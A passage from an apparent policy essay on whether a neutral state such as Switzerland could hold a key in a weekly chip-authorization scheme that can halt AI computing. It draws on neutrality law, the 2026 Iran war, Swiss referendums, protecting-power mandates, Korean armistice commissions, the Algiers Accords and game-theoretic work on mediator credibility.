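The neutral would have a good answer, because Article 9 of the convention requires impartial application and doesn't mention equal effects. A neutral that closed its cables to both sides would nearly always hurt one of them more. Switzerland has applied the principle even when the result was harsh. Swissinfo reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government used emergency powers to block exports to Ukraine of goods with a possible military use, because neutrality law bars military support for either side regardless of who started the war. The powers expired after four years, and the government then dropped a long-disputed bill to replace them.

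The quorum gives the neutral a stronger defence if the United States and China are fighting each other. Under 3-of-3, it is hard to accuse the neutral of doing China a favour by withholding, since China could have stopped the chips by itself, although China might have secretly asked the neutral to take the blame. Under 2-of-3, the neutral has no such defence, because its casting vote would help one belligerent whatever it did. A state that takes its neutrality seriously should therefore prefer 3-of-3, despite the greater risk of accidental halts. Such a war would probably end the scheme within weeks, though, since whichever country was behind would have a strong reason to withhold its own signature as a weapon.

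A war between one of the rivals and a country with no key is more likely, and more awkward for a neutral key holder. If the United States is fighting a country with little AI, a halt takes a military tool from the United States and almost nothing from its opponent. The opponent could not have stopped the chips itself, so the argument from the quorum does not apply.

The neutral could still argue that the rule is the same for everyone. It could also say that signing, like withholding, has uneven effects because it preserves the leader's advantage, so no available choice affects both sides equally. These arguments would be far more convincing if, before the war, the neutral had published its grounds for withholding signatures, and if those grounds concerned the danger of particular AI systems and had nothing to do with the fighting.

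A Security Council mandate would remove much of the legal difficulty. Even an essay on Lottaz's blog *Neutrality Studies*, which favours a strict reading of neutrality, accepts that a UN decision can lift the duty not to disadvantage a belligerent. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could not order a halt that either opposed, and a neutral signer is supposed to cover the case where both oppose it.

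### Overflights and arms exports in the 2026 Iran war

Switzerland had to apply the law of neutrality to the United States in 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, but the Swiss government, the Federal Council, took about two weeks to classify the fighting as a war. The Social Democrats criticized the hesitation, while two parties further right defended it, as Marjanović (2026) reported in *Federal Council has made up its mind*. There is a legal reason to wait, because neutrality law applies only once a conflict reaches a certain duration and intensity, according to *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026), a German-language factsheet from the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA). A state that signed compute authorizations every week and took as long to classify a conflict would have to decide twice whether to sign before it knew whether it was dealing with belligerents.

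Swissinfo's *Swiss neutrality and the war in Iran* notes that the US government was avoiding the word "war". Switzerland therefore had to contradict the American description of events before it could apply its own neutrality rules.

On 14 March the Federal Council ruled on five American requests to fly military aircraft over Switzerland. The FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026) records that the Council rejected two requests connected with the war and approved one maintenance flight and two transport flights. The rejected requests were for reconnaissance aircraft. Swissinfo's *Neutral Switzerland denies airspace for US military flights to Iran* reports that the United States had made 11 requests by 23 March, of which Switzerland had approved four and the United States had withdrawn one. Switzerland also rejected a request from the United Arab Emirates.

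The aviation office approved flights only if they were clearly unrelated to the conflict or served humanitarian or medical purposes. If a request went beyond normal traffic and officials could not determine the flight's purpose, the Federal Council had instructed them to refuse it.

The Federal Council decided on 20 March that Swiss law ruled out new licences to export war materiel to any country in the Iran conflict (*Iran conflict*, 2026). In practice this affected only the United States, because Switzerland had granted no definitive licences for Israel or Iran in years. Existing American licences remained valid because officials judged the goods irrelevant to the war, but a group of experts from three ministries would keep them under review.

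Evelyne Schmid, a professor of international law in Lausanne, said that Bern could go further and suspend or even revoke licences it had already granted, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US*. Defence Minister Martin Pfister said he did not fear a backlash from President Trump, because Washington already knew the principles of Swiss foreign policy.

This is decent evidence that a neutral state will apply its rules to a great power, even when the burden falls on only one side. Switzerland also continued to represent American interests in Tehran, so neither government saw the decisions as a reason to end that arrangement. But the stakes were low, because American aircraft could fly around a small country and arms already under licence could still be exported. Withholding a signature would stop AI computing across the American economy, and nobody could work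 around it.

Swiss officials could also sort the requests, letting a transport plane through and turning a reconnaissance plane away. A signer with an all-or-nothing signature could not, because withholding it would stop the hospital's chips along with the army's. The Swiss habit of refusing in doubtful cases would also suit a signer poorly. Evidence about the danger of an AI system will often be unclear, and a signer that withheld its signature whenever it was unsure might halt the world's chips several times a year. It would need a different threshold from the one Switzerland uses for aircraft.

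### Sanctions on Russia and the votes of 2026

The argument over Russia has been mostly about neutrality policy. European powers recognized Swiss neutrality in 1815, and the Swiss constitution has referred to it since 1848. The constitution requires the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality but does not define it or make it a goal of the state. According to an FDFA factsheet, the constitution's drafters considered neutrality a means to an end, and later revisions kept to this view. Governments have therefore been able to adjust the policy. In a 1993 white paper, for example, the Federal Council concluded that Switzerland would be safest if it cooperated with others as far as neutrality allowed.

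Switzerland made its biggest recent adjustment to its neutrality on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. After a short hesitation, the Federal Council adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia, and it has since adopted most of the later ones. Ignazio Cassis, who held the rotating Swiss presidency that year, defended the decision by saying "Playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral", as SwissCommunity reports. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) made the narrower legal argument that the law of neutrality forbids military support for a belligerent and that economic sanctions are not military support.

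Switzerland followed the law of neutrality, by its own reading, in two decisions that drew complaints from opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral, according to a Swissinfo opinion piece that calls the Swiss sanctions on Russia a fatal decision. Ukraine's supporters objected to the other decision. In the same year, Switzerland refused to let Denmark pass on 22 Swiss-made armoured vehicles to Ukraine, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *В Швейцарии на референдуме поддержали смягчение ограничений на экспорт оружия*.

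Opponents of the sanctions collected signatures for a constitutional amendment, the Neutrality Initiative. It would have declared Swiss neutrality "perpetual and armed" and banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. It would also have banned non-UN sanctions on belligerents, except for measures to stop others from evading sanctions. On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters and all 26 cantons rejected it, on a turnout of 47.06%, according to Anews.

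The Federal Council had campaigned for a no vote, arguing in *Neutrality initiative* (2026) that neutrality had lasted because governments applied it flexibly. Cassis, by then foreign minister, said that it "does not require an automatic response". After the result he insisted that voters had not rejected neutrality itself and that current practice could continue. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* quotes Fabio Wasserfallen, a political scientist in Bern, as saying that voters like neutrality, approve of how the government applies it and generally support the sanctions.

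The initiative's supporters argued that a constitutional rule would protect neutrality from outside pressure and preserve Switzerland's credibility as a mediator. Moscow agreed with them that the sanctions breached neutrality and urged a yes vote. Christoph Blocher, the billionaire politician who spent 2 million francs on the campaign, said Russia now saw Switzerland as a party to the conflict. Chinese state media were more detached. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported Cassis's reassurance and the verdicts of several Swiss newspapers, but quoted no Chinese official.

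Both camps' arguments have some merit when applied to a signer. The United States and China would want to know in advance how a neutral would behave, and a government that weighs its interests case by case is hard to predict. Beijing in particular could conclude from Switzerland's 2022 sanctions on Russia that the Swiss would side with the West in a crisis. That conclusion would have some basis, although Bern adopted the sanctions in response to an invasion, and a signer would be responding to a dangerous AI system.

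On the other hand, a signer has to exercise judgement, and the stricter rule might have made that impossible. In a war, a belligerent could have described a halt in authorizations as a sanction that the UN had not approved, and asked the Swiss to explain how their constitution allowed it. The September vote left Switzerland legally freer to withhold authorization, but somewhat less credible in Moscow.

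A second vote, on 29 November, moved Swiss practice further from the initiators' idea of neutrality. In it, 54.3% of voters approved easing the War Materiel Act, the law behind the March decision on American arms. The old text banned exports of war materiel to any country in an armed conflict, which was stricter than neutrality law. The new text allows exports to 36 partner states even while they are at war. According to the Swiss government, the main conditions are that the buyer must not use the goods in that war and that the export must be consistent with neutrality law, human rights and other international obligations.

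The list includes the United States but not China. Swiss President Guy Parmelin said the vote showed partners that Switzerland was reliable while respecting neutrality, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Opponents warned that it would weaken neutrality. The duty of equal treatment still applies and rules out Swiss arms for Ukraine, as Fakti's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports* explains. But in another war like the one with Iran, Switzerland could license American purchases that it had to refuse in March, as long as the goods were not for use in that war. The list concerns arms and has no legal bearing on chips, but Beijing can see from it which countries Switzerland names as partners.

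The November vote also shows how a signer's mandate could end up on a ballot. Parliament had already passed the arms amendment when opponents forced the referendum by submitting 58,767 valid signatures. Opponents of a law or treaty that made Switzerland a signer could probably do the same, and a campaign over whether to hold a veto on the world's AI would attract attention from both rivals.

### Other candidates

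Besides Switzerland, Le News (2022) listed Austria, Finland, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Sweden and Vatican City as neutral in March 2022, and noted that each had its own definition of neutrality. Other states are non-aligned, meaning they avoid the great powers' alliances but do not necessarily accept the legal duties of neutrality. The table compares Switzerland with seven of the more plausible candidates. The objections column is a judgement, since the United States and China have not publicly discussed signers.

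| Candidate | Basis of neutrality | Military ties | Likely objection | Interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Recognized in 1815; constitution since 1848 | No alliance; cooperates with European forces | Beijing: follows most EU sanctions | Research offices of American AI companies |
| Austria | Constitutional law of 1955 | EU member, outside NATO | Beijing: bound by EU sanctions | Modest |
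| Ireland | Government policy | EU member, outside NATO | Beijing: economic dependence on American companies | European headquarters and data centres of American technology companies |
| Costa Rica | Proclaimed in 1983; no army | Party to an inter-American defence treaty with the United States | Beijing: relies on American protection | Small |
| Holy See | Lateran Treaty of 1929 with Italy | None | Beijing: diplomatic relations with Taiwan | No industry; popes speak publicly on AI |
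| Singapore | Non-aligned | No formal alliance; hosts American ships and aircraft | Beijing: member of Pax Silica | Chip production and data centres |
| India | Non-aligned | No formal alliance; has nuclear weapons | Beijing: border dispute; Washington: ties with Russia | Large national ambitions |
| Qatar | None; active mediator | Hosts a major American air base | Beijing: the American base | State fund invests in AI |

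Austria comes closest to Switzerland in law, and its constitution defines its neutrality more firmly. But as an EU member, it cannot opt out of EU sanctions by itself, so if adopting the sanctions on Russia compromised Switzerland's neutrality, it compromised Austria's too. Ireland has the same problem, and its tax revenue depends heavily on American technology companies, which would lose a great deal in a halt.

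The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, does best on the military and commercial tests. It has no alliance, no AI industry and almost no economy that a halt could damage. But Beijing would have to trust a state it has no diplomatic relations with, and the popes' public statements about AI could make either rival doubt that the signer had an open mind. Costa Rica meets Buterin's only criterion because it has no army, but it could do very little to resist pressure from the United States.

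Singapore shows how AI can divide states that avoid military alliances. In December 2025 it was the only Southeast Asian signatory of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) also lists Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel as members, all close American partners. Singapore makes around 10% of the world's chips and has attracted billions of dollars of data centre investment from companies such as Amazon and Google.

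Specialists told Ang that membership gives Singapore a say in American plans for chip production, protection against supply shocks and access to the latest AI. Washington could take away any of these benefits from a signer that withheld its signature. Chinese officials would notice this and worry about it, as they would with any other candidate that joined the group. Ang's interviewees expected the group to grow soon.

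India is the hardest to call neutral in this contest. It wants to be an AI power itself, and Indian and Chinese troops fought on their shared border in 2020 and again in 2022. A bloc that wanted a say in AI development might well choose India to represent it, but India would then be a third competitor with a key.

Qatar has no tradition of legal neutrality and hosts American forces, yet Iran and the United States accepted its help in 2026. Cassis thanked Qatar for its mediation when he received its prime minister in June, according to SRF's *Krieg im Nahen Osten*. Pakistan, which also mediated in the war, is not a permanent neutral either. Both governments evidently care more about whether a mediator is useful than about its status under the Hague Conventions. But they can ignore a mediator or send it home, and they could not ignore a signer with a veto, so they would probably demand more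 of the signer than they did of Qatar.

### When neutrality ends

Finland and Sweden, both on Le News's list of neutrals, have since joined NATO. Finland joined in April 2023, about a year after the list appeared, and Sweden in March 2024, after staying out of wars for some two centuries. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed public opinion in both countries within months, and no rule of international law obliged them to remain neutral. Even Hague Convention V allows a state to withdraw on a year's notice.

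Anyone choosing a signer in 2021 could reasonably have picked either country. By 2024 an American ally would have held the key, and it might have been difficult to take back. If the designers had fixed the public keys in the chips' circuits, Finland would have kept its veto over installed chips until they wore out.

A treaty could require a signer to give up its key when it stops being neutral, and the chips could carry a reserve signer's public key from the start. It is harder to decide when neutrality has ended. If the United States and China could decide this together, they could dismiss a neutral for withholding its signature. A clause that named a checkable event, such as joining a military alliance, would be safer. It would have applied to Finland and Sweden, but it would not settle Russia's complaint about Switzerland, which has joined no alliance.

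## What neutral states have done for hostile powers

Governments that have broken off relations often ask a neutral state to handle their remaining business with each other, usually under a protecting-power mandate, in which the neutral looks after one country's interests in the other. Switzerland represented 35 states during the Second World War, including the major warring powers, under more than 200 mandates, according to DW's *Moscow* (2022). The tasks that hostile governments have trusted neutrals with matter if that past trust is a neutral's advantage over a panel of scientists.

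### How a protecting-power mandate works

Articles 45 and 46 of the main treaty on embassies, the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961), allow one state to protect another's interests in a third country. If countries A and B break off relations, Article 45 requires B to protect A's embassy building, property and archives, even if the two are at war. A may entrust the building, and the protection of its interests and citizens, to a third state that B finds acceptable. Under Article 46, a country with no embassy in B may ask a state that has one to protect its interests temporarily, if B consents beforehand.

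A mandate needs the agreement of the neutral state as well as both hostile powers, so any of the three governments can prevent it. According to the FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*, Switzerland can either offer its services or wait for a request. The Swiss Federal Council's *Good offices* records that when Iran and Saudi Arabia fell out, both accepted Switzerland in this role before the Swiss government gave its own approval in October 2017.

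Most of a protecting power's work is clerical. It passes on messages, handles passports and visas, helps citizens in trouble and looks after property. Swiss Review distinguishes this from a rarer mandate under the Geneva Conventions, in which the protecting power checks how a belligerent treats prisoners of war and civilians. This role is closer to inspection, but the protecting power still cannot release prisoners.

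The state being represented pays the expenses. Switzerland charged the United States about 2 million Swiss francs a year for its work in Iran, according to a 2012 ETH Zurich report cited by Swissinfo.

Articles 45 and 46 set no term or notice period for a mandate. A mandate depends on the consent of all three governments, so any of them can end it by withdrawing. Most mandates, though, end because the two hostile countries reconcile. Switzerland represented the United States in Cuba from 1961 until Washington and Havana restored relations in 2015, as a former Swiss ambassador recalls in Fortune (2026). The Saudi–Iranian mandates were no longer needed once those two countries reconciled in 2023. A neutral party would be far harder to dismiss if its public key were built into a chip's circuits.

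### Switzerland between Washington and Tehran

Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and took its staff hostage. The United States broke off relations with Iran the following April, and in May 1980 Switzerland took on the mandate to represent US interests there, with Iran's approval. Swiss Review and the former ambassador say the United States asked Switzerland to take it on, while Swissinfo's *Swiss embassy in Iran remains operational but with reduced staff* says Switzerland offered.

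By 2014 a team of ten was looking after about 10,000 registered American and dual citizens from offices separate from the Swiss embassy. The role occasionally became more political. The FDFA's *Switzerland's good offices* (2020) describes a prisoner exchange in June 2020 that Swiss officials helped to arrange, in which a freed American landed in Zurich on his way home.

Usually, though, Switzerland delivers the messages it is given, sometimes with an explanation of the context. Laurent Goetschel, director of the research institute Swisspeace, told Mavris in *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* that "Switzerland is essentially a postman". Swiss consular officials said they had no advance warning when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Iranian and American delegations had held talks in Geneva through Omani go-betweens. A Swiss signer should therefore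 not count on Washington or Beijing to share what they know about a dangerous AI system just because it holds a key.

The mandate remained in force after the attack. On the first day of the war, the FDFA described the Swiss channel as active and working in both directions. The department had already cut its Swiss staff in Tehran from 14 to 10. Four more left on 3 March. On 11 March the embassy closed, and the ambassador and the remaining five Swiss staff drove out of Iran.

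The ministry said it could exercise the mandate "independently of geographical location", according to The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*. The American embassy in Bern respected the decision to close the Tehran embassy and thanked the Swiss staff, as News' *Switzerland closes Iran embassy over increasing security risk* (2026) reports. That month, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told reporters that Switzerland "continues to play a constructive role", according to Swissinfo.

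Pakistan, not Switzerland, mediated the ceasefire of early April. Later that month, after Bern had consulted Iran and the United States, four Swiss employees returned to Tehran to prepare the embassy's reopening. A Swiss government release explains that they could not yet offer consular services. HotNews' *Elveţia îşi redeschide progresiv ambasada din Iran* reports that, according to the foreign ministry, the channel had stayed open throughout the closure. The ministry does not disclose who sent what through it, so outsiders do not know how much either side used it.

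In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on ending the war, and then met at the Bürgenstock, a resort above Lake Lucerne. The FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026) describes Pakistan and Qatar as the mediators and Switzerland as the "facilitator". Switzerland supplied the venue, which the parties and the mediators had chosen, provided soldiers to guard it and closed the airspace.

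Vice-President J.D. Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, led the delegations. The talks ran through the night of 21 June and produced a high-level committee and a plan to reach a final agreement within 60 days. The mediators spoke of "encouraging progress", according to The National (2026).

According to Trend's *Iran says foreign embassies in Tehran remain fully operational*, American forces struck Iran again on 8 July after an attack on a merchant ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump declared the ceasefire suspended. The 60 days ran out on 17 August with no final agreement, according to Ara's *The agreement between the United States and Iran wins* (2026).

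Iran sent a new offer through Qatar and Pakistan around the start of November, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Vermittler führen Gespräche* (2026). Later that month, Ghalibaf claimed that American officials had asked Vladimir Putin to persuade Iran to talk to them directly. The White House did not directly answer a question about the claim, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran claims US asked Russia to mediate between Tehran and Washington* (2026).

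At the UN in New York that autumn, Swiss foreign minister Cassis said that Bern could start talks but could not force anyone to compromise, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss maintain efforts to find global peace*.

Swiss politicians disagree about whether the mandate is worth keeping. Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* collected their views as the war began. Gerhard Pfister of the Centre Party thought Switzerland's good offices had served the Iranian people very badly and the war had made the mandate superfluous. His party colleague Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter wanted Bern to use it to calm the conflict and to offer Geneva for negotiations. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party defended it as mostly consular work whose value would return once the fighting died down, and thought closing a channel would be pointless.

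Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, blames the mandate for Switzerland's soft line on Tehran, including its decision not to adopt some European sanctions. This criticism is the most relevant to a signer because, if she is right, a neutral state will bend its policy to keep a prestigious role. A signer equally keen to keep its role would find reasons to sign, because using the veto would be the surest way to lose it.

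Switzerland could decide its own conduct but had almost no control over the governments it served. It could close its embassy, reword a covering note or give up the mandate. It could not hold back an American message that it thought unwise, or at least nobody has reported that it did. Both governments could have ended the mandate at any time in 46 years, and neither has.

### Russia's refusal in 2022

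Ukraine broke off relations with Russia after the invasion of February 2022, and on 10 August it asked Switzerland to represent it in Moscow, according to RFE/RL. The Swiss foreign ministry said a mandate could take effect only if Russia agreed, Swissinfo reported. Russia refused the next day. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, said Switzerland had lost its neutral status by joining the Western sanctions and could neither mediate nor represent anyone's interests, including Russia's in Kyiv.

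The consent rule allowed Russia to refuse, and Switzerland could not appeal. But Moscow applied its principle selectively. Switzerland had represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia since the aftermath of their 2008 war, and DW still listed both mandates as current on the day of the refusal. Russia evidently judged each arrangement by its usefulness and cited neutrality when it wanted to refuse.

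The refusal deprived Ukrainian citizens in Russia of some help. The same quarrel would do more damage in the weekly scheme. Suppose Beijing accepted a Swiss signer and, after a later round of sanctions, declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Under a protecting-power rule, the Swiss role would end. Under Buterin's rule, the chips would still require a Swiss signature that China no longer regarded as legitimate, and China could protest by withholding its own signature.

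### Inspectors in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 asked neutral states to check whether both sides were keeping to a limit on weapons. That job is closer to a key signer's than delivering messages is.

Neither side was allowed to build up its forces. Each could replace a worn-out aircraft or gun only with another of the same type, one for one, and had to bring replacements through five named ports of entry. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to watch those ports with 10 inspection teams stationed there and keep another 10 for investigations elsewhere. It reported its findings to a joint commission of the two armies and had no power to punish anyone.

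The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. The UN Command, which led the American and allied forces, nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The Chinese and North Koreans nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. They had first wanted the Soviet Union itself and dropped it only after a long argument in which the UN Command gave up Norway.

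The commission had two members from each camp and no chairman to break a tie, so it could agree on very little. The UN Command complained that the North was bringing in jet fighters by routes that avoided the ports, and that the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked or diluted investigations. South Korean President Syngman Rhee's government regarded those members as spies, and in 1955 crowds in the South attacked the compounds where the inspectors lived. The Swiss and Swedish governments soon asked for the commission to be reduced or abolished.

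The UN Command ended the inspections in the South in June 1956, and those in the North also stopped. A year later the Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the limit on new weapons, and in early 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea. North Korea eventually removed its own nominees. It refused to accept the Czech Republic as Czechoslovakia's successor, so the Czechs left in 1993, and it forced out the Poles in 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers are still posted on the southern side of the border and report mainly to one of the two parties.

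The inspectors could formally decide what to investigate and what to report, but either side could stop their work by obstructing them or could expel them. The weapons limit ended soon after their expulsion, though the expulsion did not itself restart the war.

Each side in Korea chose half of the commission's members, which is a warning for anyone who wants to split the neutral key. If Washington and Beijing each chose half of the key holders, a majority decision would again require the two camps to agree. In Korea, deadlock prevented inspections and the military build-up continued, whereas deadlock among the key holders would stop the chips.

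A second body from the same armistice, the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, took actual custody of more than 22,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners who did not want to go home. The UN Command had been holding them, and the two sides had argued about them for over a year of the war before agreeing to hand them over. The commission had the same four members plus India, which chaired it, could break ties and supplied the guards. Officials from the prisoners' home countries were to have 90 days to persuade them to return.

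The process stalled, and most prisoners never attended an interview. The Chinese and North Koreans wanted more time, while the UN Command insisted that the men go free on schedule. India would not declare them free on its own authority. In January 1954 it returned them to the armies that had captured them, and the UN Command released its share within days. So a neutral with a casting vote and several thousand soldiers of its own acted on a reading of its mandate that neither side liked, but it did so by giving back the prisoners it held.

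### An offer to monitor a nuclear test halt

In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania began the Six-Nation Initiative, a campaign against the nuclear arms race. Greece belonged to NATO, so the group was not legally neutral, but none of its members had nuclear weapons and they came from five continents.

The six countries wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing nuclear weapons. The standard objection was that neither could be sure the other had stopped. At a summit in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, the six offered to help place seismic instruments at both powers' test sites and to watch for explosions from stations in their own countries. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, but seismologists can usually tell the two apart.

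The Soviet Union, which had halted its own tests a year earlier, was receptive, but the Reagan administration refused. It held that the United States needed to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, and this main objection had little to do with the monitors. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The six would have had hardly any discretion, since their job was to measure and report. The instruments could have worked. In the summer of 1986, American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. But the American government did not want a halt, and its refusal alone kept the role from starting. A neutral signer would face the same problem at the founding stage. It can help two governments that want a limit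 and distrust each other, but it cannot make them want one.

### Algeria and the escrow account

The 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran gave a neutral state more consequential authority than any other case here, though only for about a day.

Iran held 52 Americans hostage, and the United States had frozen roughly 12 billion dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government would be the first to release what it held, and Iran refused to negotiate face to face. Algeria, which was then looking after Iranian interests in Washington, carried proposals between them for months. The resulting Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981 were declarations by the Algerian government that Iran and the United States agreed to, so Iran never had to sign a treaty with the United States.

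An escrow arrangement solved the problem of who went first:

1. The United States moved just under 8 billion dollars to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Iran let the hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government certified that all 52 had safely left Iran.
4. On that certificate, the central bank instructed the Bank of England to pay out the money. Part of it went to Iran, and the larger part went to pay off or secure American and other banks' loans to Iran.

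The hostages flew out on 20 January and the money was transferred the same day. Algeria could have blocked the deal by refusing to certify that the hostages had left. But that was the only fact it had to judge, and anyone at the airport could check it. Algeria had no say over whether the exchange was fair. Its task in the escrow was soon complete, so neither party needed to end its role.

A weekly signature could imitate part of this. The neutral might certify a plain fact, such as that inspectors had found no training run above an agreed size, and sign automatically whenever that was true. Two rivals would accept this much more easily than a signer who judges whether AI has become too dangerous, but it would cover only the dangers they had thought to write down.

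### Whether a neutral has ever been able to overrule both sides

The evidence only partly supports the view that governments accepted these neutrals because the neutrals could not overrule them, and that governments would therefore reject a signer with a veto.

Weakness was clearly not enough to make neutrals acceptable to hostile powers. Russia turned Switzerland down in 2022 even though Switzerland could not have overruled it on anything. The six nations asked for even less authority and also failed. The inspectors in Korea could only report, but that did not protect them once both sides had something to hide.

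Some hostile governments have also accepted binding decisions from neutrals. The Algiers Accords created the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague to settle thousands of commercial disputes left over from the revolution. It has nine members, three chosen by each government and three from other countries, and it usually hears cases in panels with one member from each group. The third-country member can side with either party's member and outvote the other.

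Iran lost many cases and paid more than 2 billion dollars in awards, most of it from an account that the accords had set up at a Dutch bank. In September 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård. Iran later replaced them, and the tribunal kept working for decades.

The tribunal uses the 2-of-3 quorum. Its neutral members matter when the parties disagree, and if the parties settle a claim, the tribunal can record the settlement. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, the neutral's refusal matters only when the other two agree. The neutrals in the cases above had no such veto, so they could not stop two governments that agreed to ignore the Korean inspectors, change the escrow terms or drop a claim.

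The precedents suggest that a neutral signer could hold a casting vote, particularly on narrow questions with an agreed method of deciding them. They also give some support to having a neutral signer certify facts. None of them shows whether a neutral signer could stop two great powers from doing something both want. Such a role may still be possible, since few governments have had a reason to create one. People who expect to be tempted sometimes give a third party power over their future choices, as when a gambler asks a casino to turn him away. Two governments that feared being trapped in a race might do the same, but they would have to want the arrangement before the race became intense and be unable to revoke it later.

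### Whether anyone would believe the signer

A signer that withholds its signature will also have to explain why, and the United States and China will ask whether the explanation is honest. Political scientists have studied a similar question about mediators. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd used a game-theoretic model to argue that impartiality can make a mediator useless, contrary to the usual assumption that mediators should be impartial.

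His mediator tells one side what it has learned about the other. In a simplified version, country A is deciding whether to demand a large share *L* of some disputed good or a modest share *M*. If its opponent, B, is determined, the large demand leads to war, in which A gets nothing. If B is irresolute, it gives in. The mediator has investigated and believes that B is irresolute, with a small probability *e* of being wrong.

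Let *w* be how much the mediator cares about A's share, and *c* how much it would suffer from a war. If it tells A the truth, A demands *L*, and the mediator expects *w*(1 − *e*)*L* − *ec*. If it falsely says that B is determined, A takes the modest share and the mediator gets *wM*. It tells the truth only if

*w*[(1 − *e*)*L* − *M*] > *ec*

A mediator that only wants peace has *w* = 0. The left side is then zero and the right side is positive, so the mediator always says that B will fight. A knows this and ignores the warning, even when it is true. With *L* = 0.8, *M* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1 and *c* = 1, the mediator is honest only if *w* is above about 0.45. A should therefore believe a warning from its own friend, because the friend would have encouraged A to ask for more if that had been safe.

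Other papers have narrowed the claim. Kydd's own *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) considers two sides that would both like to cooperate but suspect each other of planning to cheat. In that situation bias is a handicap, and an even-handed mediator can be believed as long as it isn't so eager for cooperation that it would vouch for anybody. In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued that a mediator needs information from an independent source to be of help, because one that knows only what the parties tell it can do nothing for them that they could not do by talking directly.

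The evidence is mixed on whether impartial mediators do better than biased ones. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Robert Rauchhaus, 2006) found that biased mediators could be effective but that impartial ones generally did better. *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (Burcu Savun, 2008) found that both bias and independent information about the disputants made success more likely. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Isak Svensson, 2009) found that, in civil wars, biased mediators tended to produce agreements with more elaborate guarantees, such as power-sharing. Svensson suspected that neutral mediators were too quick to settle for any agreement.

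Researchers can't assign mediators at random, because warring parties choose their own. Hard conflicts may attract different kinds of mediators than easy ones, so the statistics in these studies deserve less weight than the argument about incentives.

The bias that matters in a signer is toward caution or speed. A Swiss official could treat Washington and Beijing even-handedly and still be known to prefer stopping. A signer that fears an AI disaster and loses little from a halt resembles Kydd's peace-loving mediator. If *p* is the chance of a disaster this week, *D* the signer's loss from it and *H* its loss from a halt, the signer withholds its signature when *p* exceeds *H*/*D*. The smaller *H* is, the less others can learn about *p* from its refusal.

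Suppose there are 100 alarms about AI systems over the years, and five are real. A very cautious signer withholds in all five real cases and in 40 of the 95 false alarms, so when it refuses, the chance that the danger is real is 5/45, or 11%. A signer with a stricter standard for withholding does so in four of the false alarms and four of the real cases, missing one real danger. When it refuses, the chance that the danger is real is 50%. The cautious signer's consent is more reassuring, however, so the other two signers have good reason to worry less when it signs.

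Unlike a mediator, a signer can act without being believed. If it refuses to renew an authorization, the chips stop when the authorization expires, whatever Washington thinks of the reason. Disbelief matters afterwards, because the signer has to keep refusing every week over the objections of two governments that think the alarm is false and can leave its key off the next generation of chips.

This changes the argument for choosing a neutral with nothing at stake. A signer is easier to believe when it calls a halt that would hurt its own hospitals and banks. The harm a halt would do to Switzerland seemed a drawback in a Swiss signer, but it is partly a qualification, provided it is not so great that the signer never dares to refuse to sign.

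Unlike Kydd's mediator, a signer can also let both governments check its evidence. The mediator reports on how determined a government is, which nobody can check without starting a war. But engineers in both countries can often repeat a test of an AI system. If the signer publishes the test, or shows it privately to both governments when the details are too dangerous to publish, each side can judge the evidence without having to trust the signer's temperament.

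## The ICRC as a possible signer

Five Genevans founded the ICRC in 1863 to organize care for wounded soldiers. It is still legally a private association, under the same part of the Swiss Civil Code as ordinary clubs. But the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which virtually every state has ratified, give it tasks in wartime. In a war between states, its delegates may visit prisoners of war and speak to them without guards present. It also runs an agency that traces missing people and carries news between prisoners and their families.

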